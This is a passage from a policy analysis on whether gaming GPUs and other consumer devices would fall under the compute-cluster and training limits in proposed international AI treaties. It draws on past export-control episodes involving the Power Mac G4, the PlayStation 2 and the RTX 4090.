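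A treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same limit and spells out how to measure it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets one H100-equivalent at a TPP of 15,840, using the formula from US export rules. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips whose combined TPP is more than 16 times that, or 253,440. Chips count together if any one of these conditions holds:

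- they are in the same place
- the connections between separate computers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second
- they work together over a network

Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every covered cluster and move it to a declared facility that international inspectors could visit. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were, as long as their owners did not combine them to exceed the limit or move them to avoid monitoring. Governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales for signs of new clusters.

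The book suggests a lower limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. The treaty's notes call that level clearly safe and describe the 16-chip limit as twice as high, which puts the book's limit at a TPP of 126,720. The notes describe all these numbers as guesses that need further study. The head of the new treaty agency could change the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's 15-member council approved it. A limit that spares gamers when governments sign the treaty could therefore fall quickly.

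### How many devices it takes

The table shows how many of each product an owner would need to exceed each limit. The last column shows the number needed to exceed the combined memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), which matters if a treaty counts memory as well as speed.

| Product | To exceed 8 H100s | To exceed 16 H100s | To exceed 1,280 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 19 | 38 | 41 |
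| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 36 | 71 | 81 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 65 | 129 | 107 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 | 104 | 207 | 161 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | about 16 | about 32 | 14 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (desktop AI computer) | about 64 | about 127 | 11 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 512 GB | about 140 | about 280 | 3 |
| Apple iPhone with A19 chip | about 290 | about 580 | 161 |

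To reassure individuals, the treaty draft notes that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that few people own that many. Gaming cards are much cheaper for the same speed. At their $1,999 launch price, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000, and the 19 needed to exceed the book's limit cost about $38,000, roughly the price of a new car. A buyer would also need PCs for the cards, but price is a much weaker barrier than the draft suggests.

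Electricity is a better one. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so 38 of them draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 15 ordinary American household circuits can safely supply continuously. An unusually large enthusiast machine with eight RTX 5090s would have 3.4 H100-equivalents, less than half the book's threshold.

Some businesses and institutions could exceed the limits with consumer hardware alone. The sizes here are illustrative. A gaming café with 100 PCs has about 8 H100-equivalents if it uses RTX 5060s, just under the book's limit. With RTX 5070s it has 12.5, over the book's limit but under the treaty draft's. With RTX 5080s it has almost 23 and exceeds both. An animation studio with 20 workstations, each holding two RTX 5090s, has 17. Two cafés of the same size could therefore have very different legal duties because one bought better graphics cards.

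Universities are more likely to reach the limit with data center GPUs. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is allowed because only larger clusters are prohibited. Adding one gaming PC in the same building would put the university over the limit.

Fixed limits also become stricter as hardware improves. If Nvidia's top gaming card keeps improving by about 11% a year, its pace between the last two generations, 14 cards together will exceed the 16-H100 limit in 2035. Desktop machines with data center chips are already much closer. Seven Nvidia DGX Stations together exceed that limit today, and four exceed the book's limit.

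### When neighbors form a cluster

The wording that groups chips by location could affect far more people than the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Chips in the same place count together even if different people own them and nobody has connected them. The draft gives three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. Under this wording, a dormitory where 207 students have gaming PCs with RTX 5060s would also be a covered cluster, as would a retailer's warehouse with 1,000 boxed RTX 5090s, which add up to about 420 H100-equivalents.

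The problem is easier to dismiss for phones. The draft lists NPUs among AI chips, and a large theater can hold almost 600 new iPhones. But the definition covers only chips designed primarily for AI, which excludes phone processors, and the draft leaves the details to an annex. Gaming cards are harder to exclude. The draft lists GPUs without distinguishing gaming models from data center models, and adds that AI chips may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Many people already use gaming cards for AI.

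The connection test does little to separate homes and cafés from AI clusters, because it adds up the bandwidth of all the computers. Twenty-six PCs with ordinary 1-gigabit network ports could exceed 25 gigabits per second, as could 11 PCs with the 2.5-gigabit ports often found on newer gaming models. Measuring each computer separately would work much better, since an H100 server typically has 400 gigabits per second of network capacity for each chip.

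The test for chips that work together would also apply to scientific projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins by running a shared workload over a network of volunteers' PCs. Once 38 volunteers had RTX 5090s, the project would be a covered cluster, and the treaty would require the chips to be in a declared facility. Home PCs can't meet that requirement, so the rule would effectively ban large volunteer projects, including those unrelated to AI.

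Most of these cases would disappear if the treaty counted only chips that one person or organization controls. That rule would exempt dormitories and apartment buildings but still cover the café and the warehouse, which makes more sense because a single owner could turn either stock of cards into a cluster. Governments could monitor the warehouse through sales records and exempt sealed goods from the duty to move.

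### What a memory limit would change

The draft on the book's website sets its limit by speed, not memory. Adding a memory limit would matter little for gaming cards, since it takes 41 RTX 5090s to exceed 16 H100s in memory and 38 to exceed them in speed. Computers with unified memory would be affected far more. Three of the largest Mac Studios have 1,536 gigabytes in total, enough to exceed the memory limit, although their graphics processors have only about 1% of the speed of 16 H100s.

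Whether a limit should cover three Mac Studios depends on its purpose. They are far too slow to train a large model from scratch, so a limit on training need not cover them. But they could hold a very large finished model, so a government worried about someone running a stolen model would care about memory. The model would run slowly, because each Mac Studio reads its memory at about a quarter of the H100's speed.

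A treaty could count only memory that a chip reads faster than a set rate. The Mast amendment proposed in Congress uses a memory bandwidth threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second. At that threshold, the RTX 5090's memory would count but the Mac Studio's would not. The rule would exclude almost all personal computers but still cover a room full of top gaming cards.

### Training limits on a home PC

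Both MIRI's agreement and the book's draft also limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, on any hardware. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the agency's approval. Smaller runs would need no approval.

A gaming PC can reach the approval threshold while staying well below the cluster limit. An RTX 5090 performs at most about 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would need about 276 days to reach the threshold of 10^22 operations. Four cards, about a tenth of the hardware that the cluster limit allows, would need about 69 days at peak speed. Real training usually runs well below that speed, so someone using four cards at home would more realistically need a few months.

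The book's draft would require that person to send the agency the training code before starting and to give its staff supervised access to the data. The agency would have 30 days to respond, which it could extend. Ordinary hobby projects fall far below the threshold. Adjusting an existing model for 12 hours on one RTX 5090 takes at most about 2 × 10^19 operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. Enforcing the rule at home would depend almost entirely on users' honesty, because nobody monitors small groups of chips.

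The arithmetic also helps explain why a limit of 16 H100s could work. Chips at the limit would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take those chips eight years. Unmonitored clusters could therefore do useful work but could not train anything close to today's best models in a reasonable time.

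That protection weakens if people find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues expect such progress, which is one reason their agreement also restricts some AI research.

### Should gaming cards be exempt?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. It covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer GPUs could also be used to violate an agreement. Much of its reasoning supports exempting consumer GPUs, because the enforcement methods that work for data center chips would work badly for gaming cards.

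Tracking new data center chips is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards like the RTX 5090 use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging, so inspectors at advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory plants would miss them. Governments could still count gaming chips at the factory, but the chips then pass through board makers, distributors and shops before they reach millions of owners.

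Monitoring what a chip is doing is also harder. Many proposed checks rely on security features inside the chip, which Koopmanschap and Barten note that general-purpose chips lack. They mention external devices that could monitor any chip, but say it is unclear whether these would cover every case. Putting such a device in every gaming PC would be very intrusive and bring little benefit.

Finding hidden clusters is the hardest task. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. A cluster of 38 RTX 5090s uses 22 kilowatts, about 450 times less. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as limits fall, finding hidden capacity becomes unmanageable first. At a limit of 16 H100s, it is already extremely difficult for data center chips, and adding every gaming card in the world to the search would make it harder.

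A complete exemption, however, would leave a large gap. A hundred RTX 4090s have the speed of 33 H100s, twice the treaty limit. About 236,000 RTX 5090s match the raw speed of 100,000 H100s and would cost about $470 million at the launch price, which a government or a large company could afford. Slow connections between the cards would waste much of that speed, but someone who could not legally buy data center chips might accept the waste. Similarly, a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued that AI developers have little reason today to work around the limits of ordinary hardware, but that strict rules on AI chips would give them one.

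An exemption based on quantity is therefore better. Owners could have any gaming cards, with no registration or checks, until the total reached the limit. Above it, gaming cards would count like any other chip. The book's draft already does something close to this. The main enforcement work would fall on distributors, as it would in a search for smuggled cards.

The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers would have worked the same way, but it was about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, more than 100 times the treaty limit. A treaty could also reasonably set a higher limit for gaming cards than for data center chips, since gaming cards lose more of their speed when connected together.

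### Plan A and the 5 to 10% estimate

*AI 2040*, published in July by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan starts with data centers and has the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, lists its main rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data center chips would eventually have software that either country could use to halt their work. Owners of phones, laptops and gaming PCs would have no new duties at first.

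The plan leaves these devices out largely because, by its estimate, a secret project would need about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. A project that large could hardly stay secret. Testing the estimate requires figures for consumer computing power and the size of a frontier training run.

The earlier estimate for consumer hardware, adjusted for heat, idle hours and number formats, was 0.2 to 14 million H100-equivalents, with a middle value of about 1.7 million. Five to 10% of the middle value is 85,000 to 170,000, which is close to the size of the largest AI data centers between September 2024 and February 2025. The plan's estimate is therefore plausible for the frontier models of that period, if slow connections did not reduce performance.

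This estimate looks too low for late 2026 because companies now train on far more hardware. If a frontier run uses 500,000 H100-equivalents, matching it would take 29% of consumer devices in the middle case. Slow connections between devices would raise that share. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used data center chips.

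The range of uncertainty is also much wider than 5 to 10%. Matching the largest data center of February 2025 would take 1.4% of consumer devices in the high case and all of them in the low case. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favorable review on the forum LessWrong, makes the related criticism that the plan's arguments about covert projects, though plausible, depend heavily on uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project would need.

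Counting devices also obscures how much of the risk comes from graphics cards. They hold about a quarter of consumer computing power, so a fifth to two fifths of them would match the raw speed of 5 to 10% of all consumer hardware. That is roughly 30 to 120 million cards, instead of the 265 to 700 million mixed devices that the plan's percentage implies. Gathering that many cards would still be impossible to hide, but a government watching for a secret project would learn more from bulk sales of gaming cards than from phone use.

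The estimate will also shrink if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 5 to 10% of today's consumer hardware to train would take about 0.6 to 1.3% of that hardware three years later. This matters more for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability than for one meant only to keep secret projects behind the leaders, since the best data center models would be far ahead by then.

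### If consumer production doubles

Plan A includes fallback measures in case an AI-driven economic boom greatly increases the supply of consumer hardware. If production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits, or require makers to redesign consumer chips so that people could not train AI on them. They could also combine the two by capping only ordinary chips. Without a boom, Astral Codex Ten expects production to double in the mid-2030s.

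That date depends on what "production" means. Phone sales could stay flat for decades, so a limit based on the number of devices might never take effect. In the blog post, "production" seems to mean computing power, and doubling by 2035 implies growth of about 8% a year. At 11% a year, the rate for top gaming cards, production would double by 2033. If makers raised the average speed of new phones and PCs by 30% a year as they added better NPUs, production would double in less than three years. The threshold could therefore be reached much sooner than the mid-2030s without an economic boom.

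Under cap and trade, a government would set the total computing power that makers could sell in a year and require a permit for each unit. Makers could sell spare permits to each other. If regulators measured computing power by TPP, buyers of fast graphics cards would pay the most. A permit price that added $5 to an iPhone with an A19 chip would add about $22 to an RTX 5070 and $76 to an RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 increase would be less than 4% of its launch price, which most buyers would barely notice.

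The cost could be far higher if makers of consumer hardware had to buy permits in the same market as AI companies. Plan A also caps production of AI hardware, and the passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* describe permits becoming the expensive limit on growth. At the 2025 price of an H100, computing speed equal to an RTX 5090's is worth about $13,000, more than six times the card's price. Gamers could not outbid data centers for permits, so the plan would need a separate cap for consumer products.

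The same passages show that consumer hardware would be small beside the legal data centers. The plan allows the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 70 times the high estimate of 72 million for the raw speed of all the world's consumer devices at the end of 2025. Even if consumer hardware doubled, it would add very little to the total, so the only reason to limit it would be to stop secret training.

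Redesigning chips would avoid a cap, but it's hard to see how a graphics card could be good at graphics yet unable to train AI. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that AI and graphics both consist largely of linear algebra, multiplying and adding grids of numbers. Others replied that AI chips are specialized enough for regulators to tell them apart from ordinary graphics cards, which already cost much more to train on. Both sides have a point, because a redesign could slow training without preventing it.

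If Nvidia removed the RTX 5090's special circuits for AI, which also run the features that use AI to raise frame rates in games, the card would still perform about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second for ordinary graphics. Its TPP would fall only by half, to about 3,350, but its speed in the 16-bit format often used for training would fall by about three quarters. If every consumer device lost that much 16-bit speed, a secret project that would otherwise need 5 to 10% of them would need 20 to 40%.

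Phones would be easier to change, since many NPUs are already poor at training. Makers could also use software that detected training and slowed it. But the software would have to distinguish training from other uses of the same arithmetic, and owners would have strong reasons to remove it.

Old devices would keep their full speed whatever method makers chose. If owners replaced a quarter of their devices each year, almost a third of the old ones would still be in use after four years. A redesign would therefore have to begin several years before consumer production reached the dangerous level, when forecasts of that level would still be very uncertain.

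## Past cases in which controls reached consumer products

American export controls on supercomputers covered Apple's Power Mac G4 for about four months in 1999, and in 2000 Japan required Sony to get export licenses for the PlayStation 2. Both governments soon loosened their rules. In October 2023 the United States brought Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card under its AI chip controls, and Nvidia has made slower gaming cards for China ever since. The United States has not loosened its rules for the RTX 4090.

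### The supercomputer limits and the Power Mac G4

During the 1990s the United States used export licenses to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programs. Computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), needed a license for export to certain countries. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government kept raising the limits. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the limit from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). It also redefined a supercomputer as a system of at least 2,000 MTOPS, about ten times the old figure.

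By 1999 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Vietnam and most of the Middle East, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. The limit for those countries was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers, The New York Times (1999) reported. Congress required the president to report to it before raising a Tier 3 limit, and the increase then had to wait six months.

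Apple unveiled the Power Mac G4 at the end of August 1999. Even the entry-level 400 MHz model could reach 3.2 billion floating-point operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Apple's Steve Jobs announced that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", as quoted in Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Apple then made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator called Pentium PCs "harmless".

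Jobs was probably exaggerating. The conversion isn't exact, but 3.2 billion operations per second comes to somewhere between 2,000 and 3,200 MTOPS, which is above the limit for a military buyer in China and far below the one for a civilian buyer. Exporters had to notify the government before such a civilian sale, and officials could then demand a license. The consumer exception for today's top gaming cards works in much the same way, with 25 days' notice, and both arrangements inconvenience sellers without banning sales.

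Before Apple showed the machine, the Clinton administration had decided to raise the limits. In July 1999 the White House said that companies planned to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. It also said the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power that were useful to a military and levels that were not. It concluded that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control.

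The increase took effect in January 2000, after the six-month wait, and Apple could export the G4 normally again. According to TechJunkie, the computer was over the limit for four months. Without the waiting period, the limit would have gone up before Apple sold any G4s.

| Change to the Tier 3 limits | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force in mid-1999 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
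| Announced July 1999, in force from January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| Announced February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| In force by January 2001 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 195,000 | 195,000 |

In February 2000 the White House also asked Congress to cut the waiting period from six months to one, after Congress had ignored a similar request the previous July. A spokesman, Jake Siewert, told reporters that the administration wanted its decisions to "move as quickly as the market", according to the Arms Control Association. The Mast amendment would create a similar but longer delay by freezing today's chip limits for at least two years.

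Later increases raised the limit far above the speed of consumer PCs. Intel rated its Pentium III processors at up to about 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, so the limit of 85,000 announced in January 2001 was about 32 times that rating. The same rule merged the two tiers of friendliest countries, whose buyers could then get fast computers without individual licenses, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The outgoing administration also said it would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware.

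Clinton's officials also stopped separating military from civilian buyers in Tier 3. The New York Times had pointed out in 1999 that nobody could make sure a fast PC sold to a civilian in China would not end up with the army. The data center marketing test has a similar weakness today.

### The new measure of 2006

Raising the limits did not solve the deeper problem that MTOPS had become a poor measure of what a computer could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a new formula that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, had agreed on in December 2005.

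The old formula gave credit for calculations on short numbers. By the 2000s, cheap PC processors had multimedia instructions that did many such calculations at once, and BIS found that counting them could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also treated a collection of ordinary processors as equivalent to a vector supercomputer, a specialized machine that applies one instruction to a long list of numbers. The Defense and Energy departments cared much more about vector machines.

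Officials had looked at other options since 1999. One was to count a computer's processors, and another was to include the speed of its memory or internal links. BIS rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The formula it chose, adjusted peak performance, uses only calculations on 64-bit numbers:

adjusted peak performance = peak 64-bit speed × 0.9 for vector processors, or × 0.3 for other processors

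BIS set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The Power Mac G4 would have been far below it. Its advertised speed came from 32-bit calculations, and at 64 bits the 400 MHz model performed only about 0.8 billion operations per second. Applying the weighting of 0.3 gives 0.00024 weighted teraflops, about one three-thousandth of the limit.

BIS chose 0.75 partly because Chinese organizations had already used ordinary parts to build clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It also expected this limit to reduce license applications and make things easier for people with personal computers, who had been asking about the rules because their machines were getting close to the limit.

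The 2006 rule also shows how easily officials can forget to update old thresholds. One licensing procedure still used 500 MTOPS, which BIS admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit several times. Another part of the regulations used 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a PC processor from the 1980s.

The limit still became outdated under a better formula, but more slowly. By 2024 it was 70 weighted teraflops, about 93 times the 2006 limit. A single RTX 4090 D performs 1.15 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or about 1.04 weighted teraflops, which exceeds the 2006 limit.

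TPP goes back to counting operations on short numbers, which is the right choice because AI mostly uses them. But it brings back the old problem of controls reaching consumer products. Gaming cards are very fast at short-number arithmetic and slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so a rule based on TPP covers them much sooner than one based on 64-bit speed would.

### Japan's controls on the PlayStation 2

Japan's foreign trade law required the trade ministry's approval to export goods with possible military uses if they were worth more than a certain amount, which Hong, writing for the game industry site Gamasutra, gave as $472. Officials considered what a product's components could do and what the shipment was worth, not its MTOPS rating or any other measure of speed.

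Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan on March 4, 2000. Japan's trade ministry classified the console and its eight-megabyte memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons", and it was the first game console to come under the country's export-control law, according to Widescreen Review. Officials worried that the console could be used for missile guidance because it was unusually good at handling images. Missile guidance systems typically use a camera on the missile to send pictures to an operator, who steers by them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

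According to Hong, the ministry first imposed controls in early March because of the console's encryption, then added restrictions in April because of its possible weapons uses. Sony needed a license to ship more than one console at a time, because two together exceeded the value limit. An exporter who ignored the rule could face up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times.

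Sony expected to get its permit and had dealt with the same law for other products, and its officials described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork, Widescreen Review reported. Sony's shares fell almost 9% that day, but the whole Tokyo market fell sharply after record losses in the United States, so the drop is not evidence that investors feared the controls.

The ministry soon simplified the procedure. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as explaining, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." The change came well before Sony launched the console in the United States that October.

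Fukaya's reason would apply to almost any consumer product, and it was already true in March. The ministry apparently had a list of worrying components but no test for whether the whole product was an ordinary consumer good. American rules now include such a test, which keeps the PlayStation 5 Pro from being controlled.

### The RTX 4090 in October 2023

The first American rules on AI chips, from October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded a set processing speed and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, data center chips for China with slower links. On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the link test, so slower links no longer kept a chip outside the rules.

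The RTX 4090 had been on sale for a year by then and was already about 10% over the speed limit, but its slow links to other chips had kept it out of the controls until the change. In a filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) named the RTX 4090 among the products that would need licenses for China and for other countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* noted that it was the first gaming card on the list.

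The export controls probably did not cover the RTX 4090 by accident, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) called the card "a perhaps unintended casualty". BIS's announcement exempted consumer chips and separately required notice for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". Officials evidently knew that the controls would cover some gaming cards and chose to monitor them.

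Cao reported in *Tech war* that within two days Nvidia had removed the RTX 4090 from its official store on the shopping site JD.com, and card makers including Asus, MSI and Colorful had pulled their stock. Zheng and Fan (2023), in *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar*, reported a price of 20,000 yuan at Huaqiangbei, a large electronics market in Shenzhen, up 20% in a day. The card had launched at 12,999 yuan. Online sellers were asking between 16,500 and 29,999 yuan, and Cao found a few asking the equivalent of more than $5,000.

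Vendors told Zheng and Fan that hoarding, rather than a rush of buyers, had caused the shortage. Some called hoarding a gamble, since the price could fall back if Washington lifted the restriction. Prices of the RTX 4080, which BIS had not restricted, also rose, though by less. Gamers were already paying these higher prices a month before the rule was due to take effect.

For a week, it was then unclear whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. On October 23 the US government told Nvidia that part of the rule would apply immediately. Nvidia's new filing listed five data center chips but not the RTX 4090. OC3D's *RTX 4090 Unbanned* (2023) concluded that the card could still be sold in China.

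OC3D had misread the filing. The government had brought forward the date only for products "designed or marketed for datacenters", and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, kept its original date in mid-November. Tom's Hardware confirmed this soon afterward, and Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) again listed the card as covered. Nvidia's statements had been consistent, because its two lists of chips, issued a week apart, covered different things.

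DigiTimes reported that Chinese media had reached yet another conclusion, that shops could still sell the RTX 4090 to consumers but factories in China could no longer assemble it. The assembly restriction mattered to buyers everywhere because much of the world's graphics card assembly took place in China. Tom's Hardware expected card makers to move production of the card to places such as Taiwan, at some cost.

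American gamers paid more too. The cheapest RTX 4090 at Newegg, a large online retailer, cost $1,799 when Tom's Hardware checked and $1,999 when PC Gamer did, against an official price of $1,599. PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* describes unverified photographs of Vietnamese traders with piles of the cards, supposedly bound for China. The price rise is better evidence than the photographs, though the rule may not have been its only cause.

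### Slower cards for China

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a card that just fit under the limit. It announced the card at the end of December 2023 for 12,999 yuan, the launch price of the original RTX 4090, according to Reuters' *Nvidia launches new gaming chip for China*. A spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia had "extensively engaged with the U.S. government" while developing it. The card had 14,592 general-purpose cores, 11% fewer than the original's 16,384, and the same memory. Nvidia said it was 5% slower in games.

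Reviewers found the RTX 4090D about 10% slower than the original RTX 4090 in AI work, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* (2024). Nvidia had not fully locked the card's clock speed, so owners could raise it until the card matched a normal RTX 4090. The restriction therefore reduced performance by a few frames per second for Chinese gamers who left the clock speed unchanged.

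About three months after the RTX 4090 D was announced, BIS published corrections to its rules that mentioned a limit of 70 weighted teraflops. Tom's Hardware mistakenly reported that this banned the card, which performs 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and corrected the story after hearing from Nvidia. The limit used a 64-bit measure that BIS had adopted in 2006, and it applied to whole computers whose processors share memory. Since even specialist journalists had trouble telling an old limit from a new one, shopkeepers and gamers probably would too.

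For its next generation, Nvidia prepared the Chinese version in advance and released the RTX 5090 and the Chinese RTX 5090 D in the same month, January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, the two cards have the same graphics speed and memory, but the RTX 5090 D is rated 29% lower for AI.

| Card sold in China | Launch | AI speed compared with the full card | Memory | Launch price |
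|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | Same | 24 GB | 12,999 yuan |
| RTX 4090 D | January 2024 | 11% lower | 24 GB | 12,999 yuan |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 29% lower | 32 GB | $2,299 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 29% lower | 24 GB, read 25% more slowly | $2,299 |

The RTX 5090 D lasted only a few months, because the government's new attention to memory bandwidth in April 2025 affected it too. In June, TechNode's *NVIDIA's special edition RTX 5090 DD for China to launch in August* (2025) described the card as banned and forecast a replacement with 35% fewer cores and 20 to 30% lower gaming performance.

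The forecast was too pessimistic, as Nvidia cut only the memory on the RTX 5090 D V2 and kept all the cores. Pabia (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price* that Nvidia had kept the list price and discontinued the earlier card, but that Chinese shops often charged more. Chinese buyers therefore got less memory for the same price or a higher one. The $2,299 list price was $300 above the American price of the full card.

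The V2 was still on the market in mid-2026. That June, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that China itself had banned the card and launched a new version with two power connectors, designed for overclocking. Which graphics cards are sold in China now depends on decisions by both the US and Chinese governments.

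### Nvidia's own limit on mining

In 2021 many people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid for a type of calculation that graphics cards do well. Without being asked by any government, Nvidia introduced "lite hash rate" (LHR) cards, which mined more slowly but ran games at full speed. TechPowerUp later compared the RTX 4090 D to them because in both cases Nvidia reduced one kind of computing so that it could keep selling cards to gamers.

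By the usual account, Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining first appeared on the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and roughly halved that card's mining speed. Nvidia accidentally removed the limit within weeks by releasing a test driver without it. The company put the limit on more cards that spring, but mining programs gradually recovered the lost speed and bypassed the limit fully by about May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

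Games ran as before, but the cards stayed scarce and expensive for much of that time. Miners preferred older cards, which sellers advertised as "non-LHR". Most of this history comes from hardware sites and miners' own tests, so it deserves less weight than the episodes documented in federal rules and company filings.

The mining limit is still the closest precedent for Plan A's idea of redesigning consumer chips so that people could not train AI on them. Mining Ethereum meant running one well-known algorithm over and over, which made it about as easy to recognize as any workload. Outsiders who stood to make money by defeating the limit still did so in little more than a year. AI training takes many forms, so a software limit on it would probably be harder to design and easier to get around.

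### How far the cases support a general rule

Only the Power Mac G4 fits well with a pattern in which an ordinary product exceeds a fixed limit and the government then relaxes it. The RTX 4090 came under control because BIS removed the link test a year after the card went on sale. The Japanese rule that covered the PlayStation 2 had no speed limit. The RTX 5090 comes closer to the pattern, since the 2025 card exceeded a limit that BIS had last revised in 2023, but BIS has not raised that limit.

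Companies do not always redesign their products in response to controls. Apple and Sony changed nothing because relief was at most a few months away. Nvidia designed three gaming cards for China in less than two years because it expected the controls to last and China was a large market. Companies seem to redesign a product when they expect a limit to last, so a steady supply of products just under the limit may be a sign that officials are serious about it.

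Officials eased controls quickly when they decided that a product mattered little to the danger they were trying to prevent. In 1999, American security agencies could not say what level of computing power was dangerous, and several companies were making fast PC processors. By 2023, officials believed that a top gaming card could help a Chinese company do AI work, and Nvidia had few rivals that could replace it. BIS exempted most consumer chips on the day it announced the 2023 rule, perhaps applying the most important lesson it took from the past, but it did not exempt the fastest cards.

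The cases are also too few to generalize from. Two of the four involve Nvidia, and one of those two involves no government. All four are well known because a control reached a famous product, so they cannot show how often controls miss consumer goods entirely. Most have missed them, and no American AI chip rule has covered a phone or a game console.

Nvidia's next 80-class card may cross the TPP limit just by being faster than the last one, much as the Power Mac crossed an earlier limit in 1999. BIS can currently raise the limit before that happens without the six-month wait for Congress that the Clinton administration faced.

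## Experiments and simulations with consumer hardware: what it can train and run

With enough money, a buyer could fill a data center with gaming cards and train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest models that independent groups have trained together over the internet used only about a thousandth of the computing that went into a leading model, and the biggest of those runs used data center GPUs. Gaming cards matter most for running models that someone else has already trained. In 2025 a single RTX 5090 could run models about as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, and limits on computing clusters don't affect that use.

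### A simulated stockpile of gaming cards

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), simulated what would happen if Chinese organizations bought as many top gaming cards as they could through 2035. The researchers also reviewed technical literature and interviewed distributed computing experts to estimate how much slower the cards would be than data center GPUs. The paper predates the RTX 5090 and GPT-5.

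| Scenario | How the buyers get cards | IAPS's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept modest to avoid provoking stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards stays the same |
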